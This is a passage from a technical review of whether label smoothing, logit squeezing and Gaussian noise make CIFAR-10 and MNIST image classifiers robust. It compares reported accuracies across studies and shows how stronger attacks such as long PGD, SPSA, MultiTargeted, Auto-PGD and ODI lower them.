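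So the student's robustness depended on which classes got which logits. Uniform label smoothing provides no such information because it gives all the wrong classes the same target probability. Seguin and colleagues think simple logit regularisers are unlikely to produce robust networks. But they trained their students without Gaussian noise, so the experiment doesn't rule out combining logit regularisation with noise, as Shafahi and colleagues recommend. In Shafahi and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 runs, networks trained this way kept about 50% accuracy under PGD.

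### How well the estimate predicts attacks

To test the formula, Shafahi and colleagues calculated the share of test images for which $\epsilon_L$ exceeded the perturbation limit and compared it with the accuracy under FGSM. They ran FGSM once on the cross-entropy loss and once on the difference between logits. The limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Predicted accuracy | FGSM on cross-entropy | FGSM on logits |
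|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the prediction is within 1.3 percentage points of both measurements. On MNIST it is almost 39 points too low. Shafahi and colleagues call the MNIST prediction "a good ballpark approximation", which seems to overstate its accuracy. The perturbation limit on MNIST is nearly ten times as large as on CIFAR-10, so a linear approximation has to hold over a much greater distance.

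The close match on CIFAR-10 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula and FGSM both use only the gradient at the unaltered image and so share any error that this causes. Under 20-step PGD, the same network's accuracy is 45.84%, nine percentage points lower than the formula predicts.

### Why one gradient can't rule out an attack

The earlier network has a logit gap of 1 and a gradient gap of 20. Suppose the gradient gap rises to 200 once the perturbation reaches 0.01. The first 0.01 of perturbation closes 0.2 of the logit gap, and the next 0.004 closes the remaining 0.8. A perturbation of 0.014, less than four brightness steps, is therefore enough to fool the network, even though $\epsilon_L$ is 0.05.

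FGSM can miss such a perturbation because the steepest direction may change further from the original image. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes an extreme case in networks trained against FGSM, where local maxima of the loss very close to the image misdirect the attack. The *DeepFool* attack (2015) uses the same linear approximation as $\epsilon_L$ and recomputes the gradient at each new point, as PGD does. Even so, it may not find the smallest perturbation.

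A guarantee needs the largest gradient gap anywhere in the region, as Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved. For perturbations up to a chosen radius $R$, the network's answer can't change as long as

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \min\left\{ R,\; \min_{j \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \leq R} \lVert \nabla z_y(x') - \nabla z_j(x') \rVert_1} \right\}$$

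In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so this ratio equals $\epsilon_L$ and is exact. In a deep network the maximum is hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a bound on it for networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

CLEVER, a robustness score from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), instead estimates the maximum. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and showed that gradient masking can make the score too high. His objection applies even more strongly to $\epsilon_L$, which uses the gradient at a single point. A network that is flat at the image but steep all around it would still score well on $\epsilon_L$.

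The formula's reliability depends on how the network was trained. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports how far the loss of CIFAR-10 networks departs from its linear approximation for perturbations of up to 8/255. The gap was on the order of 10 after adversarial training with one or two PGD steps, but on the order of 0.1 with four or more. Mądry and colleagues trained their network with 7 steps, which probably explains why the formula fits it so well.

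*Batch-in-Batch* (2024) points out that one-step and multi-step attacks should succeed about equally often if the loss is close to linear, so comparing them is one way to check other networks. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was ten points higher under FGSM than under 20-step PGD. The difference was more than 20 points for most of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with noise and logit regularisation by Shafahi and colleagues. The formula is therefore probably less accurate for the networks whose robustness Shafahi and colleagues use it to explain.

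### Smaller gradients are not enough either

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, make a related argument. They observe that label smoothing reduces the gradients of the logits as well as the logit gaps. Citing Shafahi and colleagues, they then write that an FGSM-like attack succeeds when

$$\epsilon \geq \frac{1}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}$$

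and conclude that a smaller gradient gap makes a network more robust, at least against gradient-based attacks. But the numerator should be the logit gap, not 1. With a 1 there, dividing all the logits by ten would seem to make a network ten times as robust. They illustrate the smaller gradients with linear classifiers on MNIST, whose gradients are simply their weights, so the reduction could be nothing more than a change of scale.

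Their analysis of a simple linear model avoids this mistake. It has two equally likely classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and independent features, each Gaussian with mean $y\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then has a worst-case accuracy of

$$\Psi\left( \frac{w^T\mu - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2 w_j^2}} \right)$$

where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Doubling the weights doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so only their direction matters. The most robust direction is

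$$w_j \propto \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max(|\mu_j| - \epsilon,\, 0)}{\sigma_j^2}$$

This classifier ignores any feature whose mean is no larger than $\epsilon$, because an attacker can cancel it out completely. With $\epsilon = 0$, the formula gives the Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate on unaltered data.

Goibert and Dohmatob trained linear classifiers on this model with a variant called adversarial label smoothing, which moves some probability from the true class to the class with the lowest logit. These classifiers were more robust than the Bayes classifier and about as accurate on unaltered data. Goibert and Dohmatob take this as a sign that smoothing moves the decision boundary into regions with few data points.

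The smoothed loss itself probably does not have this effect. With two classes, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m}) + \alpha \max(m, 0)$, which is convex in $m = y\,w^T x$. Beck and colleagues' argument for Gaussian data requires only convexity, so it applies here too. It implies that the best weights are proportional to $\mu_j/\sigma_j^2$, the same direction as the Bayes classifier. Adversarial label smoothing would therefore add no robustness in this model with unlimited data and complete training. The gain in the experiment probably came from a limited sample or from stopping the training early.

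## How much robustness on CIFAR-10 was reported without adversarial training?

There are only weak theoretical reasons to expect small logits to make a network robust, but researchers reported high accuracies under attack for networks with small logits on CIFAR-10. Most of these figures come from four studies published in 2019 and 2020. Summers and Dinneen, and separately Fu and colleagues, trained networks with label smoothing on ordinary images. Shafahi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images and used either label smoothing or logit squeezing. Goibert and Dohmatob compared standard label smoothing with three variants of their own.

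The table below shows the main results. The last column gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under the same PGD attack. Limits are in brightness steps, and where a study used two losses for the attack, the table shows the lower accuracy.

| Study | Network | Defence | Limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | FGSM | PGD steps | Accuracy under PGD | Adversarial training under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
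| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet-18 | label smoothing | 7.65 | 86.9% | 54.7% | 5, 10, 20 | 49.4%, 41.7%, 34.4% | 51.0%, 46.1%, 45.3% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | label smoothing (α = 0.8) with noise | 8 | 90.23% | 72.66% | 20 | 42.96% | 45.84% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | logit squeezing with noise | 8 | 90.49% | 71.08% | 20, 40 | 49.73%, 45.33% | 45.84% at 20 steps |
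| Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | label smoothing (α = 0.9) | 8 | 94.74% | 67.17% | 10, 20, 40 | 64.01%, 74.83%, 73.15% | 52.32%, 51.24%, 51.14% |
| Goibert and Dohmatob | ResNet-18 | Boltzmann label smoothing | 12.75 | 89.7% | 45.0% | BIM, a relative of PGD | 26.5% | not tested |

Three of the studies also ran multi-step attacks on networks with ordinary training, and those networks kept between 0.0% and 0.3% accuracy.

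### Label smoothing on ordinary images

The simplest version of the defence, label smoothing, changes only the labels. Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer network for 200 passes over the training set, with the usual random crops and mirror images but no added noise. Label smoothing lowered accuracy on unaltered test images only slightly, from 87.4% to 86.9%, while adversarial training lowered it to 75.8%.

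Under 10-step PGD, the smoothed network was 4.4 percentage points less accurate than the adversarially trained one, which took roughly ten times as long to train. Summers and Dinneen trained the latter on adversarial images only. They estimate that training on a mixture of adversarial and unaltered images would have made it 4 to 5 points more accurate on unaltered images and about as much less accurate under attack, which would have put it level with label smoothing.

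The number of attack steps affected the smoothed network much more than the adversarially trained one. Each step moved a colour value by about 2 brightness levels, so five steps could move it by about 10 at most. The permitted range is about 15 levels wide, so an attack that starts near one edge can't reach the other in five steps, but it can in ten. Yet between 10 and 20 steps the smoothed network's accuracy fell by another 7.3 points, compared with only 0.8 for the adversarially trained network. Twenty steps were therefore not enough to show how far the smoothed network's accuracy could fall, and much longer attacks did lower it further.

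Fu and colleagues reported the highest figure in the table, 74.83%, using a larger network, 34 layers deep and ten times the standard width. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 0.7 points below that of the same network without smoothing. Under the same 20-step attack, a network trained with TRADES, a later form of adversarial training, was 55.09% accurate.

Oddly, the smoothed network was more accurate under 20-step PGD than under 10-step PGD or one-step FGSM, although extra steps should strengthen an attack that is working well. This is probably because the steps also got smaller. Fu and colleagues set the step size so that the steps always added up to 16 brightness levels, the full width of the permitted range, which made each step 1.6 levels in the 10-step attack and 0.8 in the 20-step attack. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the difference between logits had little effect,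 with 74.10% accuracy at 20 steps.

All these attacks are held to the same limit, so the lowest result, 64.01% for this network, is the most informative. The well-known figure of 75% comes from a weaker attack. Fu and colleagues used that figure to show how badly PGD can overestimate robustness, not as proof of a good defence. They concluded that label smoothing does not make networks truly robust, but thought it worth using when a low level of protection is needed quickly and with few resources.

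### How much smoothing it takes

Fu and colleagues chose α = 0.9 after training networks with different smoothing strengths and attacking each with 20-step PGD. The protection became substantial only above α = 0.3, peaked at 0.9 and then declined. Some decline is inevitable, because the labels carry no information at α = 1. The strength normally used to improve accuracy, 0.1, is well below the useful range.

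Summers and Dinneen also found that accuracy under PGD rose gradually as they increased the smoothing. But accuracy under FGSM jumped from 6.1% to 38.3% with a smoothing strength of only $s = 0.01$, which gives the true class a label of 0.99. The target logit gap at that strength is still about 6.8, so the logits need not be especially small. They had no explanation for the jump. A 1% change in the labels seems unlikely to have made the network that much more robust, and the slow improvement under PGD suggests that the smoothing mostly made the gradient at the original image a worse guide for a single large step.

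Summers and Dinneen found an even clearer mismatch between FGSM and PGD results with mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions. An image that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets a label of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck. Because this softens the labels, they expected it to regularise the logits too. Their own variant of mixup raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 30.8%. Under PGD, accuracy rose from 0.0% to 0.5% at five steps and stayed at 0% at ten.

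Soft labels don't always protect a network against PGD, even when they help a lot against FGSM. Mixup softens a label only as far as it blends the image. An unblended photograph would still have a label of 1 for its true class, so mixup, unlike label smoothing, doesn't give ordinary photographs a finite target gap. Nobody tested whether this difference explains the results.

### Noise and logit squeezing

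In all their CIFAR-10 experiments, Shafahi and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 20, 30 or 40 brightness steps to the training images. They trained a 28-layer Wide-ResNet for between 80,000 and 320,000 iterations.

They attacked every network with 20-step PGD twice, once using cross-entropy loss and once using the margin loss from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner. The margin loss is the smallest logit gap with its sign reversed, which is equivalent to the DLR loss without its denominator.

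The following table shows most of their runs, with an adversarially trained network for comparison.

| Method | Noise | Iterations | Accuracy on unaltered images | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 20 | 80,000 | 92.94% | 31.27% | 32.16% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 30 | 80,000 | 91.08% | 38.26% | 39.26% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 40 | 80,000 | 87.97% | 37.12% | 36.28% |
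| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 30 | 160,000 | 90.64% | 37.67% | 39.60% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 30 | 160,000 | 90.58% | 40.22% | 39.96% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.8 | 30 | 160,000 | 90.83% | 39.20% | 37.73% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.8 | 30 | 320,000 | 90.23% | 43.51% | 42.96% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 30 | 160,000 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 30 | 240,000 | 90.55% | 47.27% | 37.25% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 40 | 320,000 | 86.12% | 46.82% | 19.27% |
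| Squeezing, β = 10 | 20 | 80,000 | 92.16% | 45.46% | 41.39% |
| Squeezing, β = 10 | 20 | 160,000 | 92.68% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Squeezing, β = 10 | 30 | 80,000 | 89.89% | 48.46% | 45.51% |
| Squeezing, β = 10 | 30 | 160,000 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Adversarial training | none | 80,000 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

Under the cross-entropy attack, the best network is one with very heavy smoothing, at 53.93% accuracy. An attack using the margin loss reduces the same network's accuracy to 40.68%. With more noise and longer training, the difference between the two attacks grows to more than 27 percentage points. At α = 0.95 the target logit gap is only about 0.4, and cross-entropy seems to be a poor loss for attacking such networks.

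Going by the lower accuracy in each row, the best label-smoothed network reaches 42.96%, below the 45.84% of adversarial training. Two of the four networks with logit squeezing beat adversarial training, by about 3 and 4 points. The claim that a regulariser can replace adversarial training rests on these two networks, but their lead is fragile. When Shafahi and colleagues doubled the margin-loss attack to 40 steps, the better network dropped from 49.73% to 45.33%. They did not report a 40-step result for the adversarially trained network, but in the other studies the accuracy of such networks barely changed beyond 20 steps.

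With the margin loss included, the smoothing strength α made little difference. With noise of 30 and 160,000 iterations, the lower accuracy stayed between 37.67% and 40.68% as α went from 0.2 to 0.95. Each setting has only one reported run, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Noise had a clearer effect. At α = 0.2, raising it from 20 to 30 brightness steps increased accuracy under PGD by 7 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 2. Raising it to 40 reduced both. Doubling the training time added 4 to 7 points for logit squeezing but had mixed effects for label smoothing. However, logit squeezing is harder to train. With a large penalty weight, the network often failed to learn even the unaltered images, which rarely happened with label smoothing.

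The table leaves out a run with α = 0.9 whose results are hard to explain. The network kept 33.89% accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy but only 2.04% under FGSM on the same loss. FGSM examples are within the same perturbation limit, so the network's robust accuracy can't be higher than 2.04%. Its accuracy on transferred attacks was about 10%, no better than guessing, so there may have been an error in the run or in how it was recorded.

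Because of the attack steps, 80,000 iterations of adversarial training took about as much computation as 640,000 ordinary iterations. The best network trained with logit squeezing needed a quarter of that computation and was about 3 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images than the adversarially trained network.

Shafahi and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 network trained with noise alone or with a regulariser alone, so it is less clear how much of the robustness came from the squeezing. Their MNIST results suggest that noise is essential, but the other studies got high PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 without it.

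### Choosing where the probability goes

Standard label smoothing treats all the wrong classes alike. Goibert and Dohmatob wrote the smoothed label in a more general form:

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{y} + \alpha\, q'$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the ordinary label, with a 1 for the true class, and $q'$ says how to share out the probability $\alpha$ taken from it. (Their $\alpha$ is the total amount removed, which Summers and Dinneen call $s$.) They proved that the loss then splits, as it does for uniform smoothing, into the ordinary loss and a penalty:

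$$L = \mathrm{CE} + \alpha\Big(z_y - \sum_k q'_k z_k\Big)$$

The term in brackets is an average of the logit gaps, weighted by the shares in $q'$. The choice of $q'$ therefore determines which gaps to shrink.

The three new variants make that choice based on the network's logits, so the labels change during training. Adversarial label smoothing gives all of $\alpha$ to the class with the lowest logit, because the network currently has the highest loss on that label. Despite its name, it does not alter the images. Second-best label smoothing gives all of $\alpha$ to the wrong class with the highest logit. Boltzmann label smoothing spreads $\alpha$ over the wrong classes in proportion to $e^{-z_k/T}$, where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the method favours low logits.

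The table shows the label each method gives the earlier picture, which has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, when $\alpha = 0.1$. It also shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.4$ and attacked with FGSM at a limit of 0.05.

| Method | Label for cat, dog, truck | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 38.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.90, 0, 0.10 | 43.3% |
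| Boltzmann (label shown for T = 1) | 0.90, 0.03, 0.07 | 45.0% |
| Second-best | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 23.1% |

Second-best smoothing did worst, which makes sense because its penalty narrows the gap between the true class and its closest rival, usually the gap an attacker has to close. The small difference between the adversarial and Boltzmann variants probably means little, because the two methods are almost identical at $T = 0.001$, the default Goibert and Dohmatob suggest. At that temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the class with the lowest logit. Goibert and Dohmatob concluded that these two variants are the best defaults but that the choice of method makes no major difference overall.

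Goibert and Dohmatob's multi-step attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM from the original image without a random start. Under BIM, the Boltzmann network had 26.5% accuracy at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 14.2% at $\alpha = 0.1$. They also used DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which both look for the smallest successful perturbation. Under DeepFool, networks trained with standard, Boltzmann and second-best label smoothing had between 3.2% and 7.3% accuracy, hardly better than the 3.6% of an ordinary network. Accuracy reached 23.1% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, but they admit in a footnote that they ran it for too few iterations and that more would have broken the networks.

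They did not train a ResNet adversarially because they lacked the computing time. Their only comparison with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 uses LeNet, a much smaller network that classified just 63.5% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training. Under BIM at the 0.05 limit, LeNet's accuracy was 16.8% with adversarial training and 14.0% with adversarial label smoothing.

They then raised the limit to 0.4, which allows a change of up to 102 brightness steps to every colour value. The adversarially trained LeNet's accuracy fell to 0.0%, as one would expect when an attacker can overwrite most of the picture, while the smoothed one still had 13.6%. The more plausible explanation is that the attack on the smoothed LeNet got stuck, since an eightfold increase in the limit barely lowered the network's accuracy. Goibert and Dohmatob instead read similar results as evidence that label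 smoothing is the better defence against large perturbations.

### Comparing the four studies

The four studies used different networks and attack settings, so a higher percentage in one of them doesn't mean a better defence. The limit of 0.05 that Goibert and Dohmatob used is about 60% larger than the usual 8/255, which makes their figures look worse than the others. Summers and Dinneen used a slightly smaller limit than usual.

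Three of the studies tested adversarial training under 20-step PGD and reported accuracies from 45.3% to 51.24%, which provide a rough baseline. The following differences are relative to adversarial training in the same study. Logit squeezing with noise was about 4 points more accurate. Models trained on ordinary images with label smoothing were 11 points less accurate in Summers and Dinneen's study and 24 points more accurate in Fu and colleagues' study.

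The figures also reflect the attacks available at the time. Three of the four studies appeared in 2019, when 20-step PGD was a common test of a defence and AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, did not yet exist. Fu and colleagues had newer attacks available, which is partly why they rejected their own 75% as a measure of robustness.

The same basic method, label smoothing without noise, had 34.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD in one study and 74.83% in another. Step size probably accounts for some of the difference. Twenty steps of Summers and Dinneen's attack can move a colour value by about 40 brightness levels in total, compared with 16 for Fu and colleagues, who found that larger steps work better against smoothed networks. The networks also differed in size, and Summers and Dinneen do not state the smoothing strength behind their figure. Neither study varied these factors one at a time on both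 networks, so it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed to the 40-point gap.

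## Do the CIFAR-10 gains survive stronger attacks?

Most of the gains do not survive stronger attacks. Label-smoothed networks that had scored between 34% and 75% accuracy fell below 10% under longer or more varied attacks, while adversarially trained networks lost almost no accuracy under the same attacks. Logit squeezing also failed in a test at a larger perturbation limit. The main exception is the network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with logit squeezing and noise. It kept 40.94% accuracy in its hardest published test, but that test was milder than some of those the other networks failed.

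### A thousand steps, and an attack without gradients

Summers and Dinneen extended their PGD attack to 1,000 steps because their label-smoothed network's accuracy was still falling between 10 and 20 steps. The longer attack reduced that network's accuracy from 34.4% to 7.2%, but barely changed their adversarially trained network's accuracy, which went from 45.3% to 45.2%. The shorter attack had missed adversarial examples for nearly four in five of the images that the smoothed network still classified correctly.

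A longer PGD attack still relies on gradients, so it can fail if they keep pointing the wrong way. For a check that doesn't use them, Summers and Dinneen turned to simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a general optimisation method from 1992. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had adapted it into an attack. It needs only the network's logits, and it tries to push the smallest logit gap, $f(x)$, below zero:

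1. The attack draws $n$ random patterns $v_1, \dots, v_n$, each of which assigns +1 or −1 to every colour value.
2. For each pattern, it measures $f$ on two images, one shifted by a small distance $\delta$ along the pattern and one shifted by $\delta$ against it.
3. It combines the measurements into an estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x+\delta v_i) - f(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i$$

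4. It takes a step against $\hat{g}$, projects the image back into the permitted range and starts again with new patterns.

To see why this works, suppose $f$ is linear around the image, with gradient $g$. The fraction then equals $v_i^T g$, and entry $j$ of the product with $v_i$ is

$$g_j + \sum_{k \neq j} g_k\, v_{i,k}\, v_{i,j}$$

The sum averages out to zero over many random patterns, which leaves the gradient. When $f$ is not linear, the estimate reflects how $f$ changes over the whole distance $\delta$, whereas an exact gradient describes only an infinitely small neighbourhood. Small bumps in the loss therefore affect SPSA less than PGD.

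SPSA's gradient estimate is noisy. If all 3,072 entries of $g$ have the same size, the error from a single pattern is typically about 55 times the size of the entry. Averaging over 2,048 patterns still leaves an error 1.2 times the entry's size. SPSA can therefore miss adversarial examples too, though for different reasons than PGD.

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to expose defences that work by "obscurity", their term for the gap between the damage an attack does and the most damage a permitted perturbation could do. SPSA cut the accuracy of the PixelDefend defence on CIFAR-10 from 75% to below 10% at the 8/255 limit. They found no comparable drop for adversarial training, which had 47% accuracy in the original kind of evaluation.

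Summers and Dinneen ran SPSA on only 1,000 test images, because all 10,000 would have taken about 90 hours. Label smoothing kept 8.9% accuracy and adversarial training kept 45.4%. With a sample of that size, 8.9% is hard to distinguish statistically from the 7.2% under long PGD, which works quite differently from SPSA.

Summers and Dinneen took the remaining accuracy as a sign that label smoothing provides a mild amount of worst-case robustness. This may overstate the robustness, since both numbers are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, and a different attack reduced accuracy to almost zero on another label-smoothed network.

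### Other targets and other starting points

Fu and colleagues tested their $\alpha = 0.9$ network, which had about 75% accuracy under PGD, against three newer attacks. The table compares the results with those for two adversarially trained networks.

| Training | PGD, 20 steps | MultiTargeted | Auto-PGD | ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 74.83% | 25.02% | 6.86% | 0.15% |
| Adversarial training | 51.24% | 50.34% | 49.35% | 49.13% |
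| TRADES | 55.09% | 52.55% | 53.15% | 52.71% |

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues introduced MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019). An attack on the ordinary margin loss raises whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. For the earlier cat picture, with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, it would start by pushing towards dog. If no permitted perturbation turns the picture into a dog, it may waste all its steps there, even though truck was within reach. MultiTargeted fixes one target class $t$ per restart and maximises

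$$-z_y + z_t$$

so every wrong class gets its turn. Fu and colleagues used 18 restarts, two for each of the nine wrong classes, with 20 steps per restart.

Their version of Auto-PGD used the same cross-entropy loss as their 20-step PGD, but it took 100 steps and started with a step size of 16 brightness levels instead of 0.8. The change of schedule alone cut the smoothed network's accuracy from 74.83% to 6.86%, so the choice of loss can't have been the main reason for the high PGD result.

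Fu and colleagues label this result "AA", for AutoAttack, which could mislead readers because they ran only one of AutoAttack's four components, the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD. Running all four, with that component at the same settings, would have left accuracy at 6.86% or lower.

The most damaging attack used output-diversified initialisation (ODI), a method for choosing an attack's starting point that Tashiro, Song and Ermon proposed in *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020). Ordinary restarts change every pixel by a random amount, and most of these changes cancel out in the logits, as they do with Gaussian noise. If $f$ is linear and its gradient entries are all the same size, a random start typically shifts a logit gap by only about 1% as much as the most harmful perturbation would. Twenty random starts therefore give twenty different images with nearly identical logits.

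ODI instead chooses a random direction in the space of logits. It draws a weight between −1 and 1 for each class, collects the weights in a vector $w$, and takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \eta \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, w^T z(x_k)\big)\Big)$$

One restart might begin from a version of the cat picture with a higher truck logit and a lower dog logit, and the next from a version with the opposite changes. The normal attack then runs from each starting image. With 20 restarts and the margin loss, Fu and colleagues reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 0.15%.

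Fu and colleagues rank the changes by their effect, with new starting points first, larger steps second and different losses last. The ranking is plausible, but the attacks differ in several ways at once. MultiTargeted and ODI used the same short steps and nearly the same number of restarts, so the drop from 25.02% to 0.15% probably comes mostly from ODI's starting points. The reason MultiTargeted did so much better than plain PGD is less clear, because they did not test 18 ordinary restarts without changing the target.

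Their tests with Carlini and Wagner's attack give a cleaner comparison. The attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of the margin loss, and the tests limit the perturbation's Euclidean length to 140/255 instead of limiting the change to each colour value. The smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when the attack started from the original image, but 8.49% when it started from an all-black image. The same change of starting image lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 43.14% to 42.12%.

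Fu and colleagues also built an attack of their own that needs no projection. For each colour value, with permitted extremes $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, they wrote

$$a = x_{\min} + (x_{\max} - x_{\min})\,\frac{\tanh w + 1}{2}$$

Any value of $w$ gives a permitted colour, so the attack can follow the gradient with respect to $w$ without constraint. Larger steps again lowered the smoothed network's accuracy more, and its accuracy kept falling as the number of steps rose from 50 to 500. The accuracy of the two adversarially trained networks levelled off sooner.

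### Logit squeezing under a tuned attack

Mosbach and colleagues tested logit squeezing and clean logit pairing in 2018, before any of the four studies with the high CIFAR-10 figures appeared. They trained their own networks because Kannan and colleagues had not released theirs. They used a 20-layer ResNet, trained for 100 passes over the training set with Gaussian noise of about 15 brightness steps. Like Kannan and colleagues, they allowed perturbations of up to 16 brightness steps, twice the usual limit.

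Their baseline attack took ten steps of size 2 from a single random start, so it could move a colour value by at most 20 levels, although the permitted range is 32 levels wide. They then searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, settled on 400 steps of size 4, and repeated that attack from 100 random starts, keeping the most harmful result for each image. They also ran SPSA. All figures below come from 1,000 random test images.

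| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 11.8% |

Under the baseline attack, logit squeezing looks much better than adversarial training. The longer attack with larger steps removes most of its accuracy, and restarts reduce it further, from 7.0% to 1.7%. Adversarial training loses less than one percentage point to the restarts, but it also ends up with only 6.7%, because 16 brightness steps (16/255) is a harsh limit for any network of this size. The test is therefore better evidence that logit squeezing failed than of how far it would trail adversarial training at 8/255.

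In Mosbach and colleagues' evaluation, logit squeezing seemed slightly more robust than adversarial training under SPSA, but further testing reversed that ranking. A gradient-free attack is a useful check, but it can be weaker than well-tuned PGD.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues found more evidence of this in *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. Their attack shifts the colours of randomly chosen squares in the image. On the same squeezed network, a single run with at most 20,000 queries per image left 7.2% accuracy, while SPSA had left 13.6% after at least 200,000 evaluations. Of two older gradient-free attacks, SignHunter left 13.2% and Bandits left 27.7%, which is no better than the ten-step PGD baseline. With clean logit pairing, accuracy under Square Attack was only 0.2%. The paper shares two authors with Mosbach and colleagues' study, so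 the confirmation is not fully independent, but it uses a very different attack.

### The network that held up best

Shafahi and colleagues' claim is harder to dismiss. They attacked one of their squeezed networks ($\beta = 10$, noise of 30 brightness steps, 160,000 training iterations) more heavily at the usual limit of 8/255. Under PGD on the margin loss, its accuracy fell from 49.73% at 20 steps to 42.36% at 100, 41.58% at 400 and 40.94% at 1,000.

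Unlike Summers and Dinneen's smoothed network, this one had nearly stopped losing accuracy by the end of the attack; it lost only 1.4 percentage points over the last 900 steps. Shafahi and colleagues concede that it is less robust than adversarial training under such long attacks, but they stress that it is more accurate on unaltered images and takes much less time to train.

Shafahi and colleagues also tried restarts, this time with the cross-entropy loss. Accuracy fell from 52.3% with one start to 50.84% with two and 49.86% with nine, and the ninth start made no difference. Ordinary random starts produce very similar logits, so repeated failures are weak evidence that attacks would fail in other parts of the permitted range. Cross-entropy was also the less effective loss on this network. They never combined restarts with the margin loss and 1,000 steps, which could have lowered accuracy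 below 40.94%.

Another of their checks was to relax the perturbation limit. If PGD works properly, accuracy should reach zero once the attacker can change the image enough. It did reach 0.00%, at a limit of 255 brightness steps and with 200 attack steps. But a limit of 255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any other, so almost any working attack should pass that test. The results at smaller limits are more worrying:

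| Perturbation limit (brightness steps) | PGD steps | Step size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 2 | 14.48% |
| 60 | 40 | 2 | 9.02% |
| 100 | 50 | 3 | 2.07% |
| 150 | 50 | 4 | 0.22% |
| 150 | 100 | 4 | 0.13% |
| 255 | 200 | 2 | 0.00% |

Shafahi and colleagues conclude from the check that PGD is not failing completely and that the network does not obfuscate its gradients. The results support only the first conclusion. The network still classified 14.48% of images correctly when every colour value could change by up to 50 levels. That would make it remarkably robust, since Mosbach and colleagues reduced their squeezed network to 1.7% accuracy with less than a third of that limit. More likely, the 30-step attack missed many adversarial examples, because it could move a colour value by only 60 levels within a range of up to 100.

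Mosbach and colleagues also combined squeezing with noise, so their result counts against this network too. But Shafahi and colleagues used a far larger network, about twice the noise and roughly four times as many training iterations, and they tested at half the limit. Any of these differences could account for some of the extra accuracy, and the smaller limit certainly makes the attacker's task harder.

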